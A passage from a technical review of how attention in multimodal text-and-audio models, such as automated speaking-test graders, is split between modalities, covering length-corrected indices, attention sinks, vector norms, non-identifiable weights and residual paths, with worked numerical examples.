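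Studies of other models support the same conclusion. On the same corpus, *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.821 for a fine-tuned audio-language model and 0.727 for BERT, an older text encoder that receives only the transcript. Oh, Kim and Chung, in *Multimodal and Multitask Learning for Predicting Multiple Scores in L2 English Speech* (2025), graded almost 30,000 answers by Korean learners on five scales. Their average correlation was 0.682 using speech alone, 0.658 using text alone and 0.734 using both.

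One likely reason for the change is that modern audio encoders can recognise words. Phi-4 can transcribe speech by itself, with about 18 errors per 100 words on the recordings that Fang and colleagues used, so a version given only the recording still has access to most of what the candidate said. The transcript, by contrast, contains no pronunciation or intonation. Grover and colleagues trained their audio encoder from scratch on about 5,600 answers per prompt, so it probably recognised few words, if any. Pre-training can't fully explain the change, though. Oh and colleagues also tried a traditional set of acoustic features without a pre-trained network, and it reached 0.665, slightly ahead of BERT. They had about 21,000 answers to train on.

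"Audio only" and "text only" therefore do not correspond exactly to delivery and content. Fang and colleagues also argue that models trained on both audio and text tend to prefer text because it makes a good score easier to achieve. When they trained another version on audio first and added transcripts later, the correlation on delivery rose from 0.831 to 0.848.

Text is more useful than audio for some tasks. *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025) describes a model that rates how well teachers and pupils talk in lessons. Its average kappa was 0.356 with text alone, 0.261 with audio alone and 0.384 with both. Audio did better than text on one component, the nature of the discourse, perhaps because it reveals how many people are speaking and for how long.

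*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) includes the two-sided test that is missing for the 2020 scorer. Its models rate translations of speech using both the recording and a transcript of the original. The larger model's agreement with human ratings was 34.4 points, and it fell by 0.3 with the wrong recording and by 30.6 with the wrong transcript. These results show, without using attention weights, that the model relies almost entirely on text.

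### Why newer papers rarely report a split

Fang and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and the two teams working on Speak & Improve below build graders that use attention, but none of them reports how much attention goes to text and how much to audio. Instead, they compare accuracy with different inputs or components.

Phan, Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2026), in *CASA*, complain that earlier studies offer limited analysis of what acoustic and textual information each contribute. Their grader has one branch for the recording and another for the transcript, and it matches the best published error on Speak & Improve, 0.358. Over ten training runs, its error ranged from 0.357 to 0.377. That spread of 0.020 is wider than the 0.016 gap between the audio-only and combined versions of Phi-4 on the same corpus, so single training runs are a weak basis for ranking inputs that perform about equally well.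 The spread is also close to the 0.023 gap that Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Session-Level Spoken Language Assessment with a Multimodal Foundation Model via Multi-Target Learning* between a speech-only grader (0.383) and the full system (0.360).

An attention share would also be hard to interpret in these designs. In Phan and colleagues' grader, the acoustic branch gives a language model four vectors and, as text, an estimate of the candidate's level. The prompt also includes the length of the answer, the proportion of silence and the number of words per second. Attention to the estimate and these measurements would count as attention to text, although most of the information in them comes from the sound.

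*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a grader that mixes the modalities even earlier. It attends to the recording as it reads the transcript one token at a time, then uses a second attention step to pool the results into one vector. Every position in that second step belongs to a word in the transcript, so adding up the pooling weights by modality would give text 100%, even though each position also contains information from the audio.

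## How sequence length and special tokens change the share

The speech scorer's text share of about 85% was close to what equal weights would have produced, because its transcripts had far more positions than its audio. In audio-language models, the audio usually has more positions than the text. Park and colleagues put a minute of speech at 750 to 1,500 audio tokens, and the text in a prompt may be only a few dozen tokens long.

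### How the number of positions enters the share

In a model with a single softmax, a modality's share depends on the sum of exp(eₜ) over its positions, and a sum is a count multiplied by a mean. If n_T and n_A are the numbers of text and audio positions, and m_T and m_A are the mean values of exp(eₜ) in each, then:

text share = n_T·m_T / (n_T·m_T + n_A·m_A)

Dividing the text share by the audio share separates the two causes:

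text share / audio share = (n_T / n_A) × (m_T / m_A)

The first factor depends on how long the inputs are and how finely the designers split them. The second is how much attention the average text position receives relative to the average audio position. When m_T and m_A are equal, the share equals the uniform baseline.

Suppose a prompt has 50 text tokens and a one-minute recording of 750 audio tokens, and each text token gets ten times the weight of an audio token. With m_T = 10 and m_A = 1, the text share is 500 / 1,250, or 40%. Audio gets the other 60% of the attention, although each audio token gets only 0.08% and each text token gets 0.8%. A researcher could correctly report either that the model attends mainly to audio or that it weights text ten times as heavily, depending on whether they compare totals or individual tokens.

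### Two indices that correct for length

Wu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in August 2025 and have since revised it, correct for length with two indices. A_T and A_O are the total attention on text and non-text tokens, and n_O is the number of non-text tokens:

Modality Dominance Index (MDI) = (A_T / n_T) / (A_O / n_O)

Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [n_T / (n_T + n_O)]

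The MDI divides the average attention per text token by the average per non-text token. The AEI divides text's attention share by its uniform baseline. Both equal 1 when every token gets the same weight and exceed 1 when text tokens get more on average. In the one-minute example, the MDI is 10 and the AEI is 0.40 / 0.0625, or 6.4.

The AEI has a maximum, because text can't get more than 100% of the attention. In the example, the maximum is 16. If text made up half of the tokens, the maximum would be 2, and an MDI of 10 would give an AEI of only 1.8. This makes the AEI a poor way to compare models whose inputs differ in length.

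The table shows the results of Wu and colleagues for the last two layers of four models.

| Model and non-text input | Text tokens | Non-text tokens | Text's share of tokens (own calculation) | Text's share of attention | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15.2 | 2,338.9 | 0.6% | 49.1% | 157.53 | 76.26 |
| Qwen2-Audio, audio | 71.0 | 80.0 | 47.0% | 50.7% | 1.16 | 1.08 |
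| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67.1 | 32.5 | 67.4% | 92.4% | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 596.9 | 24.5 | 96.1% | 86.0% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The video model and the audio model both gave text about half of the attention, but their MDIs were 157.53 and 1.16. Wu and colleagues describe the video model as an extreme case of "text dominance", although its video tokens received 50.9% of the attention. In the graph model, by contrast, text received 86% of the attention, but the MDI still favoured the graph tokens because there were so few of them.

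### Repeating the same audio

To test whether length alone can change the MDI, Wu and colleagues kept the text prompt fixed and repeated the same non-text tokens five or ten times, which added no new information. In the last two layers of Qwen2-Audio, the MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five copies and 8.70 with ten. In the graph model, it rose from 0.20 to 0.69 with five copies and 1.35 with ten, at which point a model that had favoured graph tokens appeared to favour text.

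A per-token index is supposed to be unaffected by sequence length. With a single softmax over fixed scores, ten copies of the audio would lower the text share from 51% to 9% but leave the MDI at 1.16, because the mean score of an audio token doesn't change. In Qwen2-Audio, the MDI rose instead, and the text share changed little. If the audio's total attention had stayed exactly the same, the MDI would have risen to 5.8 with five copies and 11.6 with ten, which is not far from the observed values.

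The paper doesn't report total shares for the repeated inputs, but we can estimate them if we assume the table's average token counts also apply to these runs. The MDIs then imply that text had about 54% of the attention with five copies and 44% with ten. The AEIs give 65% and 41%, so the estimates are rough, but all four are far above what fixed scores in one softmax would produce. The same calculation for the graph model gives 81% in both cases, down from 86%.

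Wu and colleagues attribute the rising MDI to dilution, in which attention spreads thinly over redundant tokens. Averaging over heads could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are equal numbers of text and audio tokens, and one head gives text 99.9% of its attention while another gives it 1%. The average text share is about 50% and the MDI is about 1. With ten copies of the audio and no change in any attention score, the heads' text shares become 99% and 0.1%. The average is still about 50%, but the MDI is now about 10. When heads give nearly all their attention to one modality, extra copies of the audio barely change its total share, but its per-token average falls because that share is divided by more tokens.

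The paper doesn't test this explanation, but one result fits it. With ten copies, the MDI in Qwen2-Audio's first two layers rose only from 1.02 to 2.80. That implies the text share fell from 48% to around 20%, which is closer to what a single softmax would produce.

Wu and colleagues caution that the repeated tokens in their experiment may disturb the model's normalisation or its encoding of position. In their appendix, they report an average of about 123 audio tokens for the early and middle layers but 80 for the last two, which suggests that they measured the layers on different sets of examples. Comparisons between layers are therefore less reliable than comparisons between numbers of copies.

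### Attention sinks

Many heads in a language model put most of their weight on a token that carries almost no information. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they tried to run models on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

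Xiao and colleagues trace the effect to the softmax. Its weights must sum to one, so a head has to assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are visible to every later token, which makes them an easy default to learn. In Llama-2-7B, the effect appeared in every layer after the first two. If Qwen2-Audio is similar, fewer heads in its first two layers would concentrate on a text token, which might be why those layers responded differently to the copied audio.

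Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch and saw the sink appear between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. In LLaMA3-8B, they found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives the token a high score, while its value vector is unusually small. When they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, models with up to a billion parameters developed no sinks.

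Sinks also seem useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop tokens from blending into one another over many layers. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' representations if the start token was missing. One head in that model attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Because the start token's value vector is small, the head does almost nothing when it attends there.

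The first token's share of attention is large and varies between models. In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that 78% of heads gave the start token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 46% of heads in the 8B version. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in their own model received 46.7% of attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Adding a gate that scales each head's output cut the average to 4.8% and slightly improved the model.

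The next table shows how this changes a reported share when a start token is added to the prompt with 50 text and 750 audio tokens and receives 4.8%, 46.7% or 80% of all attention. The other tokens keep the same weights relative to one another. All figures after the first column were calculated for this report.

| Start token's share of attention | Text share, start token left out | Text share, start token counted as text | Audio share of all attention | MDI, start token counted as text |
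|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 40% | 43% | 57% | 11 |
| 46.7% | 40% | 68% | 32% | 31 |
| 80% | 40% | 88% | 12% | 108 |

The model treats words and sound identically in all three rows, but a researcher who counts the start token as text would report a text share ranging from 43% to 88% and an MDI ranging from 11 to 108. Comparing two models this way could therefore show only how the sizes of their attention sinks differ.

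Because Glazer and colleagues report only the fraction of all attention that goes to audio, they don't count the start token as text. That fraction still shrinks as the sink grows, from 57% to 12% in the table, so a low audio share doesn't mean the rest went to words. Wu and colleagues don't discuss start tokens, but their text and non-text totals add up to 100%, so they must have either put these tokens in one of the two groups or removed them first.

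The safest choice is to report the sink separately and calculate the text-audio split from the remaining attention. This means excluding the start token's weight from the calculation but keeping the token in the input. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had a start token, and removing it at test time raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

### Template and padding tokens

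Prompts to an audio-language model also contain template tokens, such as the markers before and after the audio. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) found sinks at these markers and at some words of the instruction in speech recognisers built on Llama. The start-token sink was already in the original language model, but the others appeared during fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues suspect the model uses these tokens as anchors because every training example contains them.

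An audio marker could be counted as either text or audio, because it is a text symbol whose only purpose is to show where the audio starts or ends. If one marker took 20% of the attention in the one-minute example, the words would have 32% and the audio 48%. Text would then have a majority, 52%, if the marker counted as text, but only 32% if it counted as audio.

Ordinary instructions also count toward the text share. If 30 of the 50 text tokens were instructions and 20 were a transcript, all with equal weight, the 40% text share would consist of 24% for the instructions and 16% for what the speaker said. In the emotion-recognition task that Wu and colleagues used for Qwen2-Audio, the text prompt sets out the task. A high text share there may show only that the model attends to its instructions, not that it gives more weight to the speaker's words than to the speaker's voice.

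Padding is simpler to handle because software can mask it by setting its scores to minus infinity, which makes its weights zero. Programs often process recordings in batches and pad each one to the length of the longest. Without a mask, the share for one recording could therefore depend on the length of another in the same batch.

Masking padding keeps it from changing the total share, but not necessarily the MDI. Suppose a program pads the one-minute recording to two minutes and masks the padding. If the researcher still counts all 1,500 audio tokens, including the masked padding, when calculating the average, the text share stays at 40% but the MDI doubles from 10 to 20.

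### Sinks among image, video and audio tokens

Leaving out the start token and the template doesn't remove every sink, because some are in the non-text input. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, kept attending to the same few patches whatever word it was processing. These patches were mostly background. When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to them, performance barely changed, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random patches caused a large drop.

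These sinks seem to come from the language model. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model gives little attention to the patches that act as sinks inside the image encoder, and has its own sinks instead. The image tokens it uses as sinks are nearly the same from one image to the next, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer. Attention on them counts towards the image's share but can carry very little information about the particular image.

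Sink tokens can make video's share of attention badly misleading. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) tracked attention from the token that produces the answer in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Attention to video faded through most of the network, then jumped at layer 31 and stayed high until the end. The jump came from a few sink tokens, usually the first in a video frame. When the researchers stopped all text tokens from attending to video and audio from layer 31 onwards, accuracy on a multiple-choice test was 42.52%, compared with 42.24% for the intact model. Averaging attention over the last few layers would therefore have given video a substantial share, even though that attention made almost no difference to accuracy.

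There is less evidence about the audio tokens themselves. The sinks that Anand and colleagues describe are at markers and prompt words. Park and colleagues could predict how much attention each audio token would get from the encoder's output alone, and leaving out the sink didn't weaken the prediction in the two models they checked. In those models, at least, one sink does not fully explain the attention pattern across the audio.

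Excluding sinks requires a rule for finding them, and researchers use different ones. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token gets and the information it holds. In practice, researchers use thresholds. One threshold that Su and colleagues cite is 1,000 times the average attention. No token in an 800-token prompt could reach it, because even a token that got all the attention would have only 800 times the average. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink when the first token's average weight is above 0.3, and admit that there is no principled way to choose that number.

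In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) compared two rules for identifying attention sinks in Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes text, audio and video. Both rules look for unusually large values in a token's hidden state. The one developed for language models typically identified one token per layer. The one Kang and colleagues had used for images labelled most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks, including patches showing a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. Excluding every token the second rule labels would remove much of the input whose share the researcher wants to measure.

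Yoo and colleagues also found that suppressing attention to the sink lowered accuracy on one video benchmark from 54.14% to 48.62%. They suppressed it by setting a single number in the sink's key to zero. They think the sink's value vector adds the same signal to every token. A researcher can still leave the sink out when dividing attention between text and audio, since that signal belongs to neither, but this doesn't mean the model would work equally well without the sink.

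### What a per-token correction repairs

Dividing by the number of tokens was designed to remove the advantage that a modality gets just from having more positions, and it does so in a model with one softmax. It works less well in a model with many heads and layers, such as Qwen2-Audio, whose MDI rose more than sevenfold without any new information.

The problem is partly that tokens are arbitrary units. The MDI treats an audio token, which covers between a twenty-fifth and a twelfth of a second depending on the encoder, as equivalent to a text token, which may be a whole word. If the information in a recording is spread over 750 tokens, a low average per token may be enough, and the total is arguably the better summary of how much attention the recording received.

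The format of the input can change how much attention it gets, even when the content is the same. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni-30B 40 passages, once as speech and once as a picture of the page, with the same questions. In the second layer, the speech got 2.3 times as much attention as the page on average, and more per token. Even after correcting for length, we can't tell whether the model took more information from the speech or needs more attention to process it.

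The MDI also depends little on how useful the tokens are. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input. When they kept the tokens that the image encoder had ranked highest, the MDI fell from 15.63 to 3.46, and the model answered 33.70% of questions correctly, compared with 33.23% with the whole image. When they kept random tokens instead, the MDI fell to 3.49, but accuracy dropped to 30.29%. They also found that removing the image altogether hurt performance most on the questions with the highest MDI, where the model had seemed to favour text most strongly.

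A researcher who wants to describe allocation should therefore report the total share, the number of tokens in each modality and the weight on sinks, along with any per-token index. These figures show where the attention went and how much of the split came from length. They do not include the value vectors that the weights multiply.

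## From attention weight to effect on the score

What a position adds to a mark depends on its attention weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies. When the output layer is linear, substituting the context vector into the formula for the mark gives the exact effect of the two together:

y = b + Σₜ αₜ (u · hₜ)

If position t had all the attention, the score would be u · hₜ plus the constant b. The position's actual contribution is u · hₜ times its attention weight. A modality's contribution is its total share of the attention times the attention-weighted average of u · h over its positions.

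Suppose text has an attention share of 0.85 and an average u · h of 0.1, while audio has a share of 0.15 and an average of 2. Text then adds 0.085 to the score and audio adds 0.30, so audio supplies 78% of their combined contribution with 15% of the attention.

If text receives 85% of the attention and audio 15%, audio still adds more to the score when its average u · h is more than 5.7 times that of text. Grover and colleagues report attention shares for their speech scorer but no values of u · h, so either modality could contribute more to its score.

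Contributions can also be negative, which attention weights never are. In that scorer, audio weights were high at fillers like "um", and a high weight there may well have lowered the score. Percentages of the total are not useful when contributions have opposite signs. If text adds 0.5 and audio subtracts 0.4, text contributes 500% of the total.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed. Bastings and Filippova describe gradient × input, which multiplies the output's rate of change with respect to an input vector by the vector itself. If we hold the weights fixed, this method gives exactly αₜ (u · hₜ). But changing a word usually changes the weights too. In the three-position example, a weaker first word raised the mark because some of its weight moved to the audio.

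### The same marks with different shares

A small weight on a large vector can have the same effect as a large weight on a small one. Suppose modality m has share sₘ and we want it to have share s′ₘ instead. We multiply all its value vectors by

rₘ = sₘ / s′ₘ

and scale its weights by s′ₘ / sₘ, so that every product of weight and vector stays the same. If we do this for both modalities, the context vector doesn't change, and neither does anything the model computes from it. The output layer doesn't even have to be linear. The table swaps the shares in the example above.

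| | Share | Average u · h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, original | 0.85 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| Audio, original | 0.15 | 2.000 | 0.300 |
| Text, rescaled | 0.15 | 0.567 | 0.085 |
| Audio, rescaled | 0.85 | 0.353 | 0.300 |

Any other split would work too, as long as both shares are above zero. Adding 3.47 to the attention score of every audio position would be enough to produce the new weights.

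The model must be able to change its value vectors without changing its attention scores. This is easy when keys and values are separate. A simple scorer uses the hidden state for both, so it would have to keep key and value information in different parts of that state, as in the three-position example.

If the shares are the same for every input, as in Bai and colleagues' debate model, an ordinary linear layer can apply them as one fixed factor per modality.

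Shares that vary from answer to answer need factors that vary too. Suppose text gets 90% of the attention in one answer and 60% in another, and we want an equivalent model that gives it 50% in both. The text vectors have to be multiplied by 1.8 in the first answer and 1.2 in the second, and the audio vectors by 0.2 and 0.8. Fixed factors can't achieve any such change. The new shares have to sum to one, so for every text share s that occurs,

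s / r_text + (1 − s) / r_audio = 1

and two different values of s are enough to force both factors to equal 1. The encoder would therefore have to work out a suitable factor for each answer, which it may or may not be able to learn.

For the speech scorer, the factors would not have to vary much between grades. Changing the average text shares on prompt 1 to 50% would require text factors from 1.63 for the lowest grade to 1.71 for the highest, and audio factors from 0.37 to 0.29.

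The rescaling argument shows that an attention share alone can't establish a contribution. Training may well still leave text and audio vectors with similar effects per unit of weight, but checking this requires measuring u · h.

### What every candidate gets and what separates them

A modality can contribute most of each candidate's score and still do little to distinguish the candidates. In this invented example, text receives 85% of the attention for all three candidates, and b is zero.

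| Candidate | Added by text | Added by audio | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 0.15 | 2.65 |
| B | 2.55 | 0.30 | 2.85 |
| C | 2.60 | 0.45 | 3.05 |

Text supplies about 90% of each mark, but audio accounts for 0.30 of candidate C's 0.40 lead over candidate A. If every candidate had the average text contribution, the marks would still be spread over 0.30, compared with only 0.10 if every candidate had the average audio contribution.

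With more candidates, we can divide the variance of the marks in the same way. Writing Cₘ for the contribution of modality m:

part of the variance due to m = Cov(Cₘ, y) / Var(y)

This gives 25% for text and 75% for audio here, and the parts always sum to 100%. The division is less clear-cut when good speakers do well on both modalities, because the formula then splits variation that the two share.

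Differences between candidates are also better defined than the contributions themselves. Since attention weights sum to one, we can subtract any constant from every u · h and add it to b without changing any marks. In the first example, subtracting 0.1 would leave text with a contribution of zero and audio with 0.285, and b would increase by 0.1. This doesn't change how much each contribution varies between candidates if the shares are the same for everyone, but it can if the shares vary.

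### Vector length in transformers

Inside a transformer, a head produces a vector for later layers to use, so there is no final mark to project onto. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use the length of the vectors instead. They write the output of a head at token i as a sum over the tokens j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f applies the head's value transformation and then its output matrix. They use the norm, or length, of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to measure how much token j adds. This norm grows with both the attention weight αᵢⱼ and the length of f(xⱼ).

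They applied this to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths of f(x) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average, so the correction is modest for most tokens. It is much larger for the separator token that BERT's input format puts after each text segment. Earlier studies had found that this token gets a lot of attention, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are highest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it adds little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

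BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through the length of their vectors rather than through their attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested weights and vector lengths against human annotations. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 using weights and 25.0 using vector lengths, averaged over five training runs. Two conventional alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. The lengths therefore contained useful information that the weights lacked.

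Length still doesn't measure effect on the score, because it ignores direction. With the output vector u = (0.2, 1) from the three-position example, a state of (5, −1) has a length of 5.1 but adds nothing to the score, since 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0. Two long vectors can also cancel each other out. When a specific output is available, a signed decomposition like the one for the linear scorer is more informative. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) extends this idea to the words that audio-visual models generate.

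### When different weights give identical outputs

Rescaling changes the vectors along with the weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether the weights could change while every vector stays the same. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

The same attention output can come from different shares of attention on text. For example, suppose the value vectors of one text token and two audio tokens are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 then give an output of 0.85, as do weights of 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01, and weights of 0.92, 0.01 and 0.07.

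This is possible because there are more tokens than the output has dimensions. Brunner and colleagues prove the general case. Let A be the matrix of attention weights and T the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, so that the head's output is AT. A different set of weights A + Ã gives the same output if

ÃT = 0, each row of Ã sums to zero, and no entry of A + Ã is negative

The first two conditions have non-zero solutions whenever the number of tokens exceeds the head's dimension by more than one. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough multiple of such a solution also meets the third condition. A head in BERT-base has 64 dimensions, so any passage of 66 tokens or more is long enough. A minute of speech in an audio-language model takes at least 750 tokens.

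Brunner and colleagues then split the weights into a part that the value vectors cancel and a remainder, which they call effective attention. The original and effective weights are identical for passages of fewer than 64 tokens, but their correlation falls as passages grow longer than that. The peak of attention on the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappears from the effective version, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the token's vectors are short.

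In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks. In most of them, weight shifted from the separator token and punctuation to content words. The token that BERT places at the start of the input kept its weight, although the analysis by vector length had shown that it adds little. The two methods give different results because effective attention removes only the weight that cancels exactly, so a token with a short vector can keep its weight. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than one, so they don't add up to an ordinary percentage for each modality.

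Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the original argument, which shows that other weights would give the same output but not that the head could produce them. If a head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions, its score matrix can have at most 64 independent rows. For each of a sample of film reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long, they constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices, all of which required more independent rows than the head could provide.

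They still conclude that attention weights can be non-unique, though with less freedom to vary than the earlier proof suggests. To make the weights unique, they widen the value vectors and add the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In their test on film reviews, this kept the weights unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens, and the modified models classified text about as accurately as standard ones or better.

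In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention by mapping all weights that give the same output to one representative, which they call efficient attention. The mapping is a projection that preserves the output and keeps the weights summing to one. In their experiments with text classifiers, replacing the original weights with the projected ones barely changed the predictions.

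They also state that the projected weights are never negative and so form a probability distribution. But in the three-token example, projecting 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 as they describe gives 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. These weights sum to one and give an output of 0.85, but the third is negative.

The projection also always selects the most even set of numbers that fits, the one with the smallest sum of squares. This choice is unique, but that doesn't make it a better description of the model, which multiplied by 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. In this example, the projection would lower the text share from 90% to 76% for purely mathematical reasons.

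These experiments all used only text, so they don't show how far the split of attention between text and audio could move in practice. That depends on how similar the two modalities' value vectors are. If no combination of audio vectors resembles a text vector, weight can move within each modality but not between them.

### Paths around the attention step

Attention weights account only for information that passes through the attention step. In each layer of a transformer, a residual connection adds the token's existing vector to the attention output. That vector therefore reaches the next layer without being multiplied by any attention weight.

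In a follow-up, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much this matters in BERT-base. They divided each token's new vector into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, and calculated:

share from other tokens = ‖part from others‖ / (‖part from others‖ + ‖part from itself‖)

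The table shows how the average changes as the calculation includes more of the layer. Layer normalisation rescales each vector after the addition.

| Included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| The above and the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The above and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

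For individual tokens, the last figure ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. It was lower in larger models, at 15% in BERT-large compared with 37% in BERT-tiny. Kobayashi and colleagues think this explains why other researchers could discard learned attention patterns with little harm to performance. Each figure covers a single layer, so the influence of other tokens can build up across the network. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process each token's vector separately after attention.

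Suppose we add a residual connection to the first example, and the model makes its prediction at a text token whose existing vector adds 0.90 to the mark. Attention adds another 0.085 from text and 0.30 from audio. Audio then supplies 78% of what attention adds, but only 23% of the total of 1.285. The 23% figure assumes that the text token's vector contains nothing from the audio, but in a deep model earlier layers may already have mixed some in.

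Some models also have a parallel branch, which sends information to the output layer directly. If z is the vector from that branch and q is its learned output vector, the mark becomes

y = u · c + q · z + b

and the attention shares describe only the first term. The debate model of Bai and colleagues has such a branch. A speech scorer could have one for speaking rate or pause length. It might then depend heavily on delivery while giving the audio frames hardly any attention. The scorer of Grover and colleagues, as they describe it, passes everything through a single attention step, so its shares don't have this particular problem.

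### Constraints that give fusion weights a meaning

Rescaling works only because nothing stops the vectors from growing or shrinking. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, design a model that removes this freedom. A separate network turns each modality m into a vector fₘ, and the model combines them as

y = Σₘ √βₘ (wₘ · fₘ) + b

where wₘ is a learned vector and βₘ is the modality's relevance score. The scores are non-negative and have a limited total size. They belong to the trained model and are the same for every input, unlike attention weights.

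Their first theorem is itself a form of the rescaling argument. It shows that the model can absorb every βₘ into wₘ without changing the output. What makes the scores recoverable is a penalty on large weights during training, which makes one division between βₘ and wₘ cheaper than all the others. In the setting they use for their experiments, and with wₘ now including the absorbed factor, the result is simple:

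βₘ = ‖wₘ‖ / Σₖ ‖wₖ‖

The scores also depend on a parameter p, which sets how the model measures their total size. This formula is for p = 1, where text and audio fusion weights of length 3 and 1 give scores of 75% and 25%. With p = 2, the same weights give 68% and 32% after rescaling to sum to 100%. As p grows, the rescaled scores approach 50% each.

A penalty on wₘ is not enough. A modality's network could make fₘ ten times as long while wₘ shrinks to a tenth, and the modality would then look less relevant while adding just as much. Varshneya and colleagues found in early experiments that scores could be misleading when some modalities had high activations. They therefore subtract the average of fₘ over each training batch and divide by a measure of its typical length. The division prevents a longer fₘ from making up for a smaller wₘ. The subtraction addresses the problem of the three candidates,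 because a contribution that is the same for everyone becomes zero.

The model can also score interactions, such as a cheerful voice combined with gloomy words. To represent these, it multiplies every number in one modality's vector by every number in the other's. Without further correction, the scores exaggerated such interactions. If one number in the audio vector is always 1, the product contains a copy of the text vector, so the interaction can represent the effect of text alone. Putting the separate effects inside the interaction also reduces the penalty. Separate text and audio weights of 3 and 4 have a total length of 7, but inside one interaction they form a vector of length 5. Centring the vectors removes the constant 1. Interactions among three or more modalities need a more elaborate version of this correction.

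Varshneya and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with three input sequences, where the label depended on the combination of the first two and the third was irrelevant. Without the full correction, the model gave most of the relevance to the interaction of all three. With it, the interaction of the first two got the highest score.

Results on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the true relevance. The paper compares the relevance scores with the accuracy of models trained on one modality each. On a sentiment dataset, relevance was 0.75 for text and 0.11 for audio, and the text model was 74.2% accurate, compared with 65.5% for the audio model. On a humour detection dataset, relevance was 0.77 for text and 0.15 for audio, but the models' accuracies were almost equal, at 58.3% and 57.2%. One modality can therefore have a much higher relevance score even when both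 predict the label almost equally well.

Overlap between modalities could produce such a gap. If the text and audio vectors were identical after normalisation, then with p = 1 every way of dividing the fusion weight between them would give the same penalty, so the scores could be 90 to 10 or 10 to 90 with no change in the predictions. With p = 2, an even split would give the smallest penalty. Real transcripts and recordings differ, but they share the words, the pace and many of the hesitations, and for that shared part the relevance scores depend partly on the designers' choice of penalty.

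## How audio information reaches the prediction through text positions

Every calculation so far has counted the weight on a word as weight on text. But the vector at a word's position can also contain information from the recording. One attention step can copy audio information into that vector, and a later step can attend to it. Audio information can also enter the text before the model runs, because a machine transcript depends on how the speaker sounded.

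### Mixing inside the encoder

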